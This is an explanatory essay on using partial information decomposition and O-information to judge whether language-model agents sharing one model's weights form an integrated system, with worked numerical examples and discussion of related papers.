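# Redundant and synergistic information as a test of integration among language-model agents

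## Agents, logs and the three kinds of information

In current AI practice, a multi-agent system is a group of language-model agents that work on one task. Each agent is a language model that repeatedly reads its instructions and what has happened so far, writes text or uses a tool, and reads the result. Often all the agents run on the same model. If ten agents do, what in their behaviour would show that they form one system rather than ten similar ones?

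Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, asked when a group of language-model agents is "merely a collection of individual agents" and when it is an integrated collective. To answer this, he used partial information decomposition (PID), a tool from information theory that splits the information several variables carry about another variable into parts. Redundant information is available from each variable by itself. Unique information is available from only one variable. Synergistic information is available only from the variables taken together. Riedl proposes looking for synergy in the agents' recorded behaviour and treating it as the mark of an integrated system.

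### What ten agents on one model have in common

A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training produces. They determine how probable each possible next piece of text is, given the text so far. Agents that run on one model use the same weights, so all ten share any habit learned in training. *Augmenting Multi-Agent Communication with State Delta Trajectory* (2025) notes that many designs build every agent from a single model and vary the agents' behaviour through different profiles or access to different information.

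The agents differ in their context, which is the text the model works from at a given moment, including instructions, earlier steps, tool results and incoming messages. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* defines a multi-agent system as several model instances with separate conversation contexts and some code to coordinate them. One of its examples is a customer-support system in which an order-lookup agent reads more than 2,000 tokens (word fragments) of order history and gives the main agent a summary of 50 to 100 tokens. The two agents still have identical weights, but only the order-lookup agent has the full history in its context. Separate contexts can also overlap a good deal, since designers often copy the same background material into several of them.

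Chance can also make agents differ. A language model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, and the surrounding program draws one at a set sampling temperature. At temperature 0 the program always takes the most likely token, and at temperature 1 it uses the model's own probabilities. Between 0 and 1 it favours likely tokens more strongly than the model does. Two agents with the same weights and the same context can therefore act differently at any temperature above 0. *AgentsNet* (2025), a study of coordination among networked agents, treats its agents as randomized machines for this reason.

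A message is text that one agent writes and the program places in another agent's context. Messages can carry task instructions, intermediate results, reasoning or feedback, according to the survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026). The survey also describes agents that aligned their numerical strategies over repeated interactions without explicit messages, by observing one another's choices. Coupling means any causal influence of one agent's behaviour on another's, whether through messages, shared memory or shared feedback.

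The log is the recorded sequence of prompts, messages and actions, and it can be very large. *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, September 2026) describes a search of a DNA database by around 950 agents. The scientists behind the search, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, later examined the session transcripts to establish how the model had picked out the new enzyme family, as they report in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*.

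Riedl's logs are much simpler. Ten agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 at temperature 1 each propose an integer, and the ten integers have to add up to a hidden number. The agents exchange no messages. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. The log can be written as a table with one row per round and one column per agent. Riedl converts each guess into its distance from an equal share of the hidden number, then sorts the distances into two bins, high and low, so that each agent's action in each round is a variable with two values. Counting how often these values occur together gives estimates of the probabilities used in the rest of the method.

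### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty about a variable. For a variable Y whose values y have probabilities p(y), it is

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y),

and the unit is the bit. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit. A variable that takes one value nine times in ten and another value the tenth time has 0.469 bits, and one that never varies has none.

Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces, on average, the uncertainty about another:

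I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X),

where H(Y|X) is the entropy of Y that remains, on average, once X is known. The quantity is symmetric, so X gives as much information about Y as Y gives about X.

Suppose the right answer, Y, to a yes-or-no question is yes half the time. An agent's answer, X₁, is correct 90% of the time, whether Y is yes or no. Before the agent answers, the uncertainty about Y is 1 bit. Afterwards, it is 0.469 bits, the entropy of a two-way outcome with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. X₁ therefore provides 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits of information about Y.

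A second agent, equally accurate, gives the answer X₂. We assume its mistakes are independent of the first agent's, which is a generous assumption for two agents on the same model. The agents agree 82% of the time, with both right in 81% of cases and both wrong in 1%. The mutual information between their answers is 0.320 bits.

Conditional mutual information, I(X;Y|Z), is the information that X and Y give about each other when Z is already known, averaged over the values of Z. In the example I(X₁;X₂|Y) is zero. Someone who knows the right answer learns nothing about the second agent's reply from hearing the first agent's, because the two agree only in so far as both track the truth. Conditioning can also isolate what the second agent adds. Once the first agent has answered, the second agent's answer supplies a further I(X₂;Y|X₁) = 0.211 bits about Y. The joint information follows from the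 chain rule:

I(X₁,X₂;Y) = I(X₁;Y) + I(X₂;Y|X₁) = 0.531 + 0.211 = 0.742 bits.

### Three equations, four unknowns

Each agent alone gives 0.531 bits, which would make 1.062 if the contributions simply added up, yet together they give 0.742. Some of the information must overlap. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed a way of accounting for such overlaps. The variables that carry the information are the sources, here the agents' answers, and the variable that the information is about is the target. For two sources the joint information has four parts:

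I(X₁,X₂;Y) = Redundant + Unique₁ + Unique₂ + Synergistic

I(X₁;Y) = Redundant + Unique₁

I(X₂;Y) = Redundant + Unique₂

The three equations have ordinary mutual information on the left and four unknowns on the right, so they cannot determine the unknowns. In the example, one solution has 0.320 bits of redundancy, 0.211 bits unique to each agent and no synergy. Another has 0.531 bits of redundancy, nothing unique and 0.211 bits of synergy. Both satisfy all three equations. More generally, subtracting any amount from both unique parts and adding it to both the redundant and the synergistic parts leaves every sum unchanged. *Between Hi-Fi and MMI* (Van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo, 2026) uses the same nine-in-ten example and shows that the solutions without negative parts always lie on a line segment, so choosing a single number fixes all four parts.

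What the equations do settle is a difference. Subtracting the two single-source equations from the joint one leaves

I(X₁,X₂;Y) − I(X₁;Y) − I(X₂;Y) = Synergistic − Redundant,

which is −0.320 bits for the two agents. It is tempting to stop there and let the sign decide. Williams and Beer give a reason not to: a distribution in which, on their definition, the sources carry half a bit of redundancy and half a bit of synergy. The difference is zero, exactly as it would be if neither were present. (The O-information, a single-number summary for larger groups, is likewise a net balance.)

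Separating redundant from synergistic information therefore requires a formula for the redundant part, called a redundancy function, which then determines the other three parts. The review *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (2026) points out that classical information theory does not contain one. The many proposed functions disagree even on some simple distributions.

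The easiest candidate to compute is minimum mutual information, or MMI:

Redundant = min{ I(X₁;Y), I(X₂;Y) }.

The name comes from Barrett's *Exploration of synergistic and redundant information sharing* (2014). Barrett proved that when the sources and target jointly follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution and the target is a single number, a broad class of earlier definitions reduce to this formula. The redundancy is the smaller of the two amounts of information that the sources give individually about the target. Subtracting it from each source's own information gives the unique parts, and the rest of the joint information is synergy. For the two nine-in-ten agents, this gives the second solution above, with 0.531 bits of redundancy, no unique information and 0.211 bits of synergy.

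In any test that uses MMI, the less informative source never has unique information, because MMI counts everything that source supplies as already contained in the other. Van Santen and colleagues show that MMI also gives the largest redundancy that leaves no part negative. Since the difference between synergy and redundancy is fixed, MMI gives the largest synergy as well.

### Copy, unique and exclusive-or

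Three small cases each show one kind of information by itself, and the target in each case is one fair bit. Williams and Beer use versions of all three.

In the copy case both sources equal the target, as when two agents always give the right answer. Each alone supplies 1 bit, and both together still supply 1 bit, since there is no more to learn. The redundancy is min{1, 1} = 1 bit, so the unique and synergistic information are both zero.

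In the unique-information case, one source equals the target and the other is an unrelated coin flip. The first source supplies 1 bit about the target, the second supplies none, and together they supply 1 bit. The redundancy is min{1, 0} = 0, so the whole bit is unique to the first source.

The third target is the exclusive-or of two independent fair flips, which is 1 if the flips differ and 0 if they match. Given only one flip, the target is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, so each source alone supplies 0 bits. Both flips together determine the target and supply 1 bit. Redundancy is min{0, 0} = 0, the unique parts are 0, and the full bit is synergistic.

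| Case (all figures in bits) | X₁ about Y | X₂ about Y | Both about Y | Redundant | Unique | Synergistic | Between X₁ and X₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| One informative source | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Exclusive-or | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Any redundancy function that keeps all the parts nonnegative gives the same results as MMI in these three cases. Redundancy can't exceed the information the weaker source provides, which is zero in the last two rows. In the copy case, the fixed difference between redundancy and synergy means that redundancy is at least 1 bit, and it can't be more because neither source provides more than 1 bit.

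Most distributions contain more than one kind of information. Williams and Beer work through an example that translates easily into agents. In each round, the first agent acts, the second agent acts, or neither does, each with probability 1/3, and the target records which of the three happened. An observer who sees only one agent can tell whether that agent acted, but if it did not, two possibilities remain. The target has log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits of entropy, and the two agents together determine it.

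Williams and Beer's own redundancy function takes the smaller amount of information that either source gives about each of the target's outcomes, then averages these amounts. Either agent alone always narrows the three possibilities to two or fewer. Narrowing three to two gives 0.585 bits, which is the redundancy. A third of a bit is unique to each agent, and the last third is synergistic because only someone who sees both agents can be sure that neither acted. Synergy minus redundancy is therefore negative, even though some synergy is present.

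### Why correlation between agents is not enough

Correlation or mutual information between the agents' actions cannot replace the decomposition, because neither measure takes the target into account. The last column of the table is zero both for the case with one informative source and for exclusive-or. In both cases the sources are a pair of independent fair flips and only the target differs, so no statistic computed from the agents alone can tell the cases apart. High agreement is just as ambiguous. Two agents that match in every round share 1 bit with each other whether their common action is always right or unrelated to the task. If it is unrelated, they carry no information about the target, redundant or otherwise.

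Comparing each agent with the target separately does not solve the problem either. In the exclusive-or case, each flip has zero mutual information with the target, as does the unrelated flip in the unique case. An analyst using this method would discard all three flips as noise, including the two that jointly determine the target in the exclusive-or case.

Barrett found a similar effect in continuous data, without an exclusive-or. Two uncorrelated Gaussian sources, each with a correlation of 0.5 with the target, together carry about 0.085 bits more information about the target than the sum of what each carries alone. He also describes a source that is uncorrelated with the target but still useful alongside another source, because it helps explain the other source's value.

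### The proposed test

The test applies these definitions to a log. The agents' recorded actions are the sources, and the target is something about the task or the group's future, such as the group's total error in the next round. An analyst chooses a redundancy function, estimates the parts, and compares the synergy with the result of the same calculation on a null model, meaning shuffled or simulated data that lack the structure under test. A full decomposition for ten agents is infeasible, since eight sources already produce more than 5 × 10²² parts, so Riedl's main synergy measure takes the agents two at a time and reports the median over all pairs. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, give the general criterion that a system's behaviour is "emergent only if it carries synergistic information about task-relevant outcomes".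 They associate synergy with joint dependence, which they call integration-as-cooperation, and redundancy with sameness among the parts, which they call integration-as-oneness. The test concerns integration in the first sense, so ten agents would count as one system if their actions carry synergistic information about the outcome, and as ten similar parts if that information is only redundant.

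## The argument that shared weights produce redundancy

A short argument suggests that ten agents on one model will come out as ten similar parts:

1. Copies of a model compute the same function, so each copy repeats what the others supply.
2. A group is one integrated system only if its members together carry information that no member carries alone.
3. Therefore, sharing weights does not make copies into one integrated system.

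Riedl and Rosas give a version of this argument as the first of four principles that they think govern synergy in any system. They argue that parts that are "perfectly synchronized, cloned, or otherwise highly coupled" can supply only redundant information, and their table of design advice lists redundancy as the observable sign of identical agents. To produce synergy, the parts must have different functions or be "modularized by context". A designer can create these differences by giving agents different personas, or the differences can arise inside the system, for example when a network learns to route different inputs to different components.

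The conclusion may mean only that shared weights are not enough for integration, which is modest and hard to dispute. It may also mean that shared weights prevent integration, so that copies could never pass the test. The principle would support this stronger claim if it lacked the clause about context.

### From identical functions to identical actions

If the second agent's action always equals the first agent's, and no part of the decomposition can be negative, then all the information the two actions carry about Y is redundant. An observer who sees both actions learns no more about Y than an observer who sees one, so I(X₁,X₂;Y) = I(X₁;Y). The joint information contains two parts that I(X₁;Y) lacks, the second agent's unique information and the synergy. These must add up to zero, and since neither can be negative, both are zero. Swapping the agents shows that the first agent's unique information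 is also zero, which leaves only redundancy. *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (2014) illustrates this with two neurons that carry the same bit about a stimulus, for which a measure of redundancy should return the full bit. Williams and Beer adopted the general rule as an axiom, under which the redundant information a source shares with itself equals its mutual information with the target.

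This result is about identical actions, whereas copies of a model are only guaranteed to have identical functions. An agent's action has the form

Xᵢ = f(Cᵢ, Nᵢ),

where Cᵢ is the agent's context, Nᵢ is the random draw in sampling, and f is the function that the weights and the temperature setting determine. Copies at the same temperature have the same f. Whether they also have the same X depends on their contexts and on chance.

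The weights do not change within a log. As a random variable, they take a single value with probability 1, so their entropy is zero. Mutual information cannot exceed entropy, so the weights have no mutual information with anything in the log and cannot be the information that the copies have in common.

A habit learned in training can produce a lot of agreement without any shared information. Suppose a model at temperature 1 answers yes to a prompt 95% of the time, and two copies receive that prompt in every round. They agree in 90.5% of rounds, but the mutual information between their answers is zero, because someone who knows this rate learns nothing about one copy's answer from seeing the other's.

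Redundancy appears when an input varies and several copies of a model pass it through the same function. For example, the prompt might contain a yes-or-no reading that changes at random each round, with that reading as the target. At temperature 0, two copies with the same prompt always act alike. If they relay the reading correctly, this is the copy case from the previous section, and the claim that the copies repeat each other is fully correct.

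At a higher temperature, the copies draw their tokens separately. If each relays the reading correctly 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they match the pair of nine-in-ten agents from the previous section. MMI gives that pair 0.211 bits of synergy, while the other solution in that section gives it none. Two clones with the same prompt can therefore show some synergy under MMI, the formula that Riedl and Rosas use in their own examples. This synergy doesn't require the copies to cooperate, because it comes from having a second independent report. When the two reports agree, they are right about 99% of the time, and when they disagree, each is equally likely to be right.

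Copies that read the same prompt and have no other access to the target also cannot together carry more information about the target than the prompt does. If the reading in the prompt is right nine times in ten, even a thousand copies provide at most 0.531 bits.

If two copies of a model have unrelated contexts, as when they serve two unconnected customers, the first copy's context and random draw are independent of the second's. Applying the same function to independent inputs creates no dependence, so the two actions are also independent, whatever f is, and neither copy can be repeating the other.

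Some redundancy functions nevertheless return a positive value in such cases. Suppose each copy reviews a different half of a contract, each approves half the time independently of the other, and the contract goes through only if both approve. Each verdict alone provides 0.311 bits of information about the outcome, and MMI counts all of this as redundant. This makes sense because a refusal from either copy is enough to stop the contract. Riedl and Rosas call this mechanistic redundancy, because it comes from the way the sources determine the target, and they distinguish it from source redundancy, which comes from correlation between the sources. In a Gaussian example from *Between Hi-Fi and MMI*, where two independent sources both feed into the target, the nonzero redundancy values range from 0.068 to 0.208 bits, and MMI gives the highest. Only source redundancy fits the idea that copies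 repeat one another, so an analyst who finds redundancy among copies should check whether their actions are correlated.

In practice, most agents have contexts that partly overlap. The shared material is a common cause of their actions, and *Statistical Dark Matter* (2026) proves that redundancy dominates in a broad class of models with a common cause.

The weights still matter because they determine what an agent takes from a shared input. Suppose the prompt contains two random digits, each 0 or 1, and the question is whether they differ. Two copies of a model at temperature 0 both write down the first digit, so together they carry no information about the answer. An agent running a different model might write down the second digit, and the two digits together would give the answer. Another copy of the same model could also supply the second digit if its instructions had an extra line asking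 for it. On a natural reading, Riedl and Rosas use "modularized by context" to mean that a difference in the text substitutes for a difference in the weights.

### When the weights do vary

The weights can carry information if an analyst compares many systems that run on different models. Suppose half the systems run on a model that answers yes 90% of the time and half on a model that answers yes 10% of the time, all with the same prompt. Two agents' answers are independent within any one system's log. If the analyst pools the logs, the answers share 0.320 bits of information, because each is evidence about which model the system uses.

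The model's identity is now a variable with 1 bit of entropy, so shared weights do produce redundancy in this setting. The two agents provide as much information about the model's identity as the nine-in-ten agents provide about the right answer. If one of the models had an unmistakable turn of phrase, any single agent could provide the whole bit, and the others would add nothing.

But the redundancy is information about which model the agents run on. It appears even if the agents have never exchanged a message, so an analyst who pools logs from several models could mistake it for something the agents do together. Correlated errors on a common set of questions can appear without pooling logs across models, because the questions are the shared input.

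### Two copies with one clue each

Two copies of a model each open a file containing a 0 or a 1, chosen by a fair coin flip, and write down the digit. The question is whether the two digits differ. The copies have the same weights and instructions, but neither ever sees anything the other writes, and they could run a month apart.

This is the exclusive-or case from the previous section, so the pair supplies 1 bit about the answer, all of it synergistic. Errors reduce the amount of information, but what remains is still entirely synergistic. If each copy misreports its digit one time in ten, the pair supplies 0.320 bits, and each copy alone still supplies none.

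Copies can therefore be purely synergistic, so the stronger conclusion that shared weights prevent a group from passing the test is false. The principle in Riedl and Rosas still holds, because its qualification allows for differences in context, and the separate files are such a difference. But "cloned" must then mean identical in context and random draws as well as in weights, which makes the principle close to a truism, since parts that always do the same thing cannot add to one another.

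The example is just as much a problem for the test. If synergy about the answer were enough, these two copies would count as one system although they have no contact. Suppose they now exchange digits before answering. Each can work out whether the digits differ, so both write down the correct answer, and the pair supplies 1 bit of redundancy and no synergy. Judged by their answers, the copies stop looking like a whole and start looking like duplicates once they communicate. The design advice in Riedl and Rosas is consistent with this, since it lists full observability as lowering synergy and partial observability as raising it.

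The problem comes from the choice of target. Any two independent fair coin flips are purely synergistic about whether they match, so an analyst can find synergy between them just by choosing that target. Synergy about an outside target shows that the sources hold complementary information, but not that anything in the system combines it. The example shows that Riedl and Rosas's criterion is not sufficient for integration. This does not contradict them, because they state it only as a necessary condition.

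If the agents combine the information, this should affect what they do next, which suggests using the system's own later behaviour as the target. When the copies with no contact receive new files each round, the digits they write now carry no information about the digits they will write next, whether an observer looks at one copy or both, so the synergy is zero.

The pair that communicates has 1 bit of synergy about its own later behaviour, even though its round-two answers are redundant with each other. In round one each copy writes its own digit, then reads the other's, and in round two both write whether the digits differed. The two round-one digits together determine the round-two behaviour, but either digit alone leaves it completely uncertain. Riedl's pairwise measure has the same structure, with the present states of two agents as the sources and their joint state one round later as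 the target.

Even then, a positive score has to be compared with a baseline. Suppose the copies with no contact keep their files and write the same digits again. Each digit gives 1 bit about the pair's joint future, and both together give 2 bits. MMI divides those 2 bits into 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy, although neither copy affects the other. Integration in the sense of joint dependence therefore requires more synergy about the system's later behaviour than the agents would show if each carried on alone.

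### Oneness and cooperation

So far, integration has meant joint dependence, which makes it true more or less by definition that an integrated group must carry information no member has alone. But many people would say that ten copies of one model are one thing because they are the same, and on that view an integrated group need not carry any such information.

Riedl and Rosas adapt their distinction between integration-as-oneness and integration-as-cooperation from *Information decomposition and the informational architecture of the brain* (Luppi, Rosas and colleagues, 2024), a review of how the brain combines information. The review treats "differentiation" as ambiguous too. The term can mean that parts are strictly independent, which corresponds to unique information, or that they differ in ways that matter when they interact, which corresponds to synergy. Synergy thus counts as a form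 of both integration and differentiation, so the two cannot be opposite ends of a single scale.

The effect of removing a part is one reason to prefer the cooperation reading. In *Unravelling consciousness and brain function*, Luppi, Rosas and colleagues define redundancy as information that would remain available if one source were removed, and synergy as information that would be lost. If ten agents always give the same correct answer to a yes-or-no question, any nine of them still supply the full bit. If each agent instead holds one random digit and the question is whether the sum is odd, any nine supply no information about the answer. The second group's information therefore belongs to the group in a way that the first group's does not. An earlier *Nature Neuroscience* paper led by Luppi similarly names robustness as the advantage of redundancy and integration as the advantage of synergy.

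Griffith (2026) goes further in *Quantifying Spacetime Integration across a Partition with Synergy*, proposing synergy as the measure of integration within integrated information theory. Proponents of this theory of consciousness try to quantify how far a whole exceeds the sum of its parts. Griffith defines four candidate measures, each for a system divided into parts, and sees no major conflict between synergy and the theory's axioms. This is a good reason to think the cooperation reading captures something people have meant by integration, though it does not show that they have always meant it.

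In neuroscience they often meant something nearer to oneness. Varley, Pope and colleagues (2023), in *Multivariate information theory uncovers synergistic subsystems of the human cerebral cortex*, describe a traditional scale that runs from elements that behave independently to total integration, where every element synchronizes with every other. An earlier measure that went by the name "integration" is the total correlation, the sum of the individual entropies minus the joint entropy:

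TC = Σ H(Xᵢ) − H(X₁,…,Xₙ).

Ten agents that always give the same answer, yes half the time and no half the time, have a total correlation of 10 − 1 = 9 bits, the maximum for ten two-valued actions. Ten agents that answer at random, except that the number of yes answers is always even, have a total correlation of 10 − 9 = 1 bit. Any nine of these agents answer independently, so the constraint is detectable only from all ten answers together. By this measure, the identical agents are nine times as integrated as the second group. Varley and colleagues argue for splitting the concept of integration into redundant integration and synergistic integration.

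Identical copies of a model can also coordinate without communicating. If two copies at temperature 0 get identical prompts asking each to name the same city as the other, they will succeed every time, while two different models would succeed only if their guesses happened to match. *The Pando Problem*, an essay on what counts as an individual AI, argues more broadly that systems with similar training may coordinate without communicating, because a prediction about one of them is also evidence about the others. This similarity is a handicap when a task calls for different actions, such as naming different cities, where the two copies would always fail. Riedl chose his number-guessing task partly because identical strategies make the group's total swing back and forth around the target, and only complementary ones succeed.

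The essay's title refers to a grove of about 47,000 genetically identical aspens in Utah that grow from a single root system. One can count the grove as one organism or as many. The trees share both genes and roots, but a cutting planted elsewhere would share only the genes. Copies of a model that never communicate are like the cutting, because they share weights but have no connection to one another.

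Those who think that sameness unifies copies would say that shared weights are enough to make them one. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) explains that if a model identifies with its weights, its self can exist in several places at once and need not end when one instance ends. In one of the paper's scenarios, the researchers tell a model that an identical deployment is running in an independent environment and ask whether that deployment is also the model itself. A yes would express the view that sameness unifies copies in its purest form, since the two deployments do not influence each other.

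There are serious objections to giving the weights this role. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that the thing a user talks to is best understood as a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, rather than the abstract model. On that view, ten agents with separate conversation histories are ten entities. *Different senses in which two AIs can be “the same”* distinguishes sharing a model from sharing a context, internal activations (the values a model computes as it processes text) or a reward in training. For example, two different models could share a context and a reward, but no weights, by taking turns writing one text and receiving a single reward for it.

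The question also has legal consequences. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on liability, describes a hypothetical agent that creates seventeen instances of itself to work on a network, and asks whether to count them by model, by instance or by shared goals. It warns that two instances may behave alike while pursuing different goals, or differently while pursuing the same goal. This limits any test based on recorded behaviour, whichever meaning of integration it adopts.

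If sameness is what makes a system one, redundancy among copies is evidence for integration rather than against it. But redundancy in a log is a poor guide to the sameness that shared weights provide. Two copies with unrelated contexts can have no source redundancy, and two different models can have a great deal if they read the same thermometer. An analyst can check the system's configuration to find out whether ten agents run on the same weights. It is harder to establish whether the agents' present actions jointly affect what the group does later, and the analyst needs the log for that.

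## Which causal structures produce redundancy and which produce synergy

Agents that share weights can have redundant or synergistic information as a group, depending on how their inputs and messages are connected. For a few simple arrangements, we can tell which kind dominates from theorems alone, without examining logs. These theorems use the O-information, a single number for a whole group of variables.

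### The O-information

The total correlation (TC) from the previous section, the individual entropies minus the joint entropy, measures how much the variables constrain one another. A second quantity, the dual total correlation (DTC), measures how much uncertainty they have in common:

DTC = H(X₁,…,Xₙ) − Σ H(Xᵢ | all the others).

Each term in the sum is the uncertainty about one variable that remains for someone who knows all the others. Subtracting these private amounts from the joint entropy leaves the uncertainty that two or more variables share. Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying high-order interdependencies via multivariate extensions of the mutual information*, defined the O-information as the difference:

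Ω = TC − DTC.

Ω is positive when redundancy dominates and negative when synergy dominates. It has no target variable, so all the variables have the same role.

Three identical fair bits have individual entropies that sum to 3 bits and a joint entropy of 1 bit, so TC is 2. None of the bits has any private uncertainty, so DTC equals the joint entropy, 1, and Ω = +1. In an exclusive-or triple, the individual entropies also sum to 3, but the joint entropy is 2, so TC is 1. Any two of the bits determine the third, so again none has private uncertainty, DTC is 2, and Ω = −1.

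| System (all figures in bits) | TC | DTC | Ω |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three identical bits | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| Exclusive-or triple | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Ten agents that always give the same answer | 9 | 1 | +8 |
| Ten agents whose number of yes answers is always even | 1 | 9 | −8 |
| Five separate pairs of agents, each pair always matching | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The third and fourth rows are the two groups from the previous section, which are at opposite ends of the O-information (Ω) scale. Rosas and colleagues proved that Ω lies between −(n − 2) and n − 2 for n two-valued variables. Apart from relabelling the values, only identical copies reach the maximum and only a parity rule (a fixed odd or even total) reaches the minimum. A score near the minimum also limits how much information any two agents can share. For example, if ten agents with two possible actions each have a score of −7.5, no pair can share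 more than half a bit.

For three variables, Ω equals redundancy minus synergy in the decomposition, whichever variable is the target. Ω is therefore +0.320 bits for the right answer and the two agents that are each correct nine times in ten. For two variables, Ω is always zero.

With more variables, an O-information of zero is ambiguous. It can mean that there is no dependence beyond separate pairs, as in the last row of the table, or that redundancy and synergy cancel, since the scores of independent subsystems add up. For example, three identical agents and an unconnected exclusive-or triple have a combined score of zero. Riedl and Rosas list the O-information among the ways to avoid a full decomposition. Computing it for ten agents takes only 21 entropies, although estimates from limited data are biased.

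### Common causes and common effects

*Statistical Dark Matter* proves that Ω is never negative in a tree, a system in which each variable has at most one direct cause among the others. The proof lists every cause before its effects and writes Ω as a sum of n − 2 terms. Each term is the information one variable shares with all the later ones, minus what it still shares with them once its own cause is known. No term can be negative, because knowing the cause never increases the shared information. It removes whatever the variable shared with other branches of the tree, and it cannot add to what the variable shares with its own effects, since the cause influences them only through the variable.

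In one kind of tree, a single common cause directly influences every other variable, and there are no other connections. Ω then equals the total correlation of the effects. A prompt broadcast to several agents is such a common cause if it varies from round to round, the agents sample independently and they exchange no messages. When the prompt contains one random bit and three agents copy it, their answers have a total correlation of 2 bits, so Ω for the prompt and the agents together is +2 bits. If the prompt never changes, the agents' actions are independent and Ω is zero.

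Another kind of tree is a chain, as when agents pass a message down a line. Ω is then the sum of the mutual information between variables two steps apart. Suppose the first agent writes a random bit, and the second and third each relay what they receive with 90% accuracy. The first and third agents match 82% of the time, which gives Ω = +0.320 bits. The right answer and the agents that each report it correctly nine times in ten have the same score, because their joint distribution is the same as the chain's. An analyst therefore cannot tell from the data alone whether the middle variable passed information along or sent it in both directions.

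The sign reverses when several independent variables jointly influence one further variable. *Statistical Dark Matter* proves that Ω is never positive in this case and equals minus the dual total correlation of the causes given the effect. This is because learning the effect makes the causes informative about each other, which statisticians call Berkson's paradox. In the contract example from the previous section, the two reviewers decide independently, but once someone hears that the contract failed, learning that one reviewer approved reveals that the other refused.

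For the two verdicts and the outcome, Ω is −0.189 bits. Under MMI, the same system has 0.311 bits of redundancy and 0.5 bits of synergy, so the theorem establishes only which of the two is larger.

An agent that combines other agents' messages is a common effect of their messages. But the theorem also requires the messages to be independent, and they rarely will be when the agents have read the same prompt. For any system, Ω is the total correlation of the first n − 1 variables minus their dual total correlation given the last one, so dependence among the messages raises Ω.

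This effect can be large in a group where three agents vote yes or no and a fourth reports the majority. If the voters flip independent fair coins, the group's score is −0.5 bits. If each voter instead relays the same random bit from a common prompt with 90% accuracy, the votes have a total correlation of 0.731 bits and the score rises to +0.689 bits. The fourth agent does the same thing in both cases, so a designer who adds an agent to combine the others' work cannot assume that the group's score will be negative.

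### A hidden coordinator

The common-cause theorem includes the cause among the variables. A log may omit the cause, for instance if a scheduling program assigns the work and nobody records the program's internal state. The following constructed example, which is not from the papers, shows how much the omission matters.

In each round, a coordinator picks one of the four strings 000, 011, 101 and 110 at random. It gives each of three agents one digit of the string, and each agent writes its digit down. The agents exchange no messages. The number of 1s is always even, so any two digits determine the third, but one digit by itself gives no information about either of the others. The agents alone therefore form an exclusive-or triple and score −1.

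We can add the coordinator's choice as a fourth variable. It has four equally likely values, so its entropy is 2 bits, and it determines all three digits. The individual entropies add up to 5 bits and the joint entropy is 2, so TC is 3. No variable has private uncertainty, so DTC is 2, and Ω = +1. This agrees with the theorem, since the three digits have a total correlation of 1 bit.

The same agents writing the same digits show mostly synergy or mostly redundancy, depending on whether the analyst includes the coordinator. Both scores are correct. The digits follow a joint rule that no pair of them reveals, but the rule comes from outside the agents.

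An ordinary broadcast prompt can have the same effect. Suppose three copies of a model receive a prompt with two random digits. Following separate instructions, the first copy reports the first digit, the second reports the second digit, and the third reports whether the two digits differ. The copies alone score −1, although a common cause explains everything they do.

An analyst can avoid mistaking such a score for cooperation by recording the shared inputs and checking whether any dependence remains given those inputs. In both examples none remains, because the inputs determine every digit.

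### Synergy from a shared environment

Under stronger assumptions, a hidden common cause cannot produce net synergy. Abril-Bermúdez, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Environment-Driven Emergence of Higher-Order Collective Behavior*, studied three variables that random shocks push up or down. Some shocks are private to one variable, and others come from an environment that all three share. If the variables do not interact, each one follows

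dzₖ = μₖ dt + θₖ dWₖ + fₖ(t) dW.

Here μₖ is a constant drift, dWₖ is the private noise and θₖ is its strength. The shared noise is dW, and fₖ(t) is how strongly variable k responds to it at time t. The O-information covers only the three variables, so the environment is a hidden variable, like the coordinator.

The shocks are Gaussian and simply add up, so the three variables are jointly Gaussian and Ω depends only on their correlations:

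Ω = ½ log₂ [ (1 + 2ρ₁₂ρ₁₃ρ₂₃ − ρ₁₂² − ρ₁₃² − ρ₂₃²) / ((1 − ρ₁₂²)(1 − ρ₁₃²)(1 − ρ₂₃²)) ].

Abril-Bermúdez and colleagues proved that Ω cannot be negative if the responses fₖ are constant. A short calculation shows why. With constant responses, every correlation is a product, ρᵢⱼ = aᵢaⱼ, where aₖ² is the fraction of variable k's variance that comes from the environment. Writing sₖ for aₖ², Ω has the same sign as

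s₁s₂s₃ (2 − s₁ − s₂ − s₃ + s₁s₂s₃),

and this is never negative when the three fractions lie between 0 and 1. In one of the paper's cases, the private noise strengths are 0, 0.25 and 0.15 and all three responses are 0.2. The formula gives +0.207 bits, and simulations gave 0.205.

Responses that change over time can produce synergy without any interaction. In one simulation, the first variable's response stayed constant, the second's faded, and the third's rose before fading. The score started positive and became negative. Suppose, as an extreme case, that one variable responds to shared shocks all day, a second only in the morning and a third only in the afternoon. The second and third are uncorrelated because shocks in the two halves of the day are independent, but the first accumulates shocks from both. Statistically, the first looks like a common effect of the other two, although they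 have no influence on it. If its correlation with each of them is 0.5, Ω is −0.085 bits, which matches the excess in Barrett's Gaussian example.

Three jointly Gaussian variables always have net synergy when an odd number of their pairwise correlations are negative, as when every pair tends to move in opposite directions. Net redundancy is possible only when none or two of the correlations are negative.

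Abril-Bermúdez and colleagues also let all three variables directly influence the first, while keeping the responses to the environment constant. Synergy appeared when this influence was negative, even without a term that depended on all three variables at once. In their simulations, the simpler terms produced synergy earlier and more strongly than the three-way term did.

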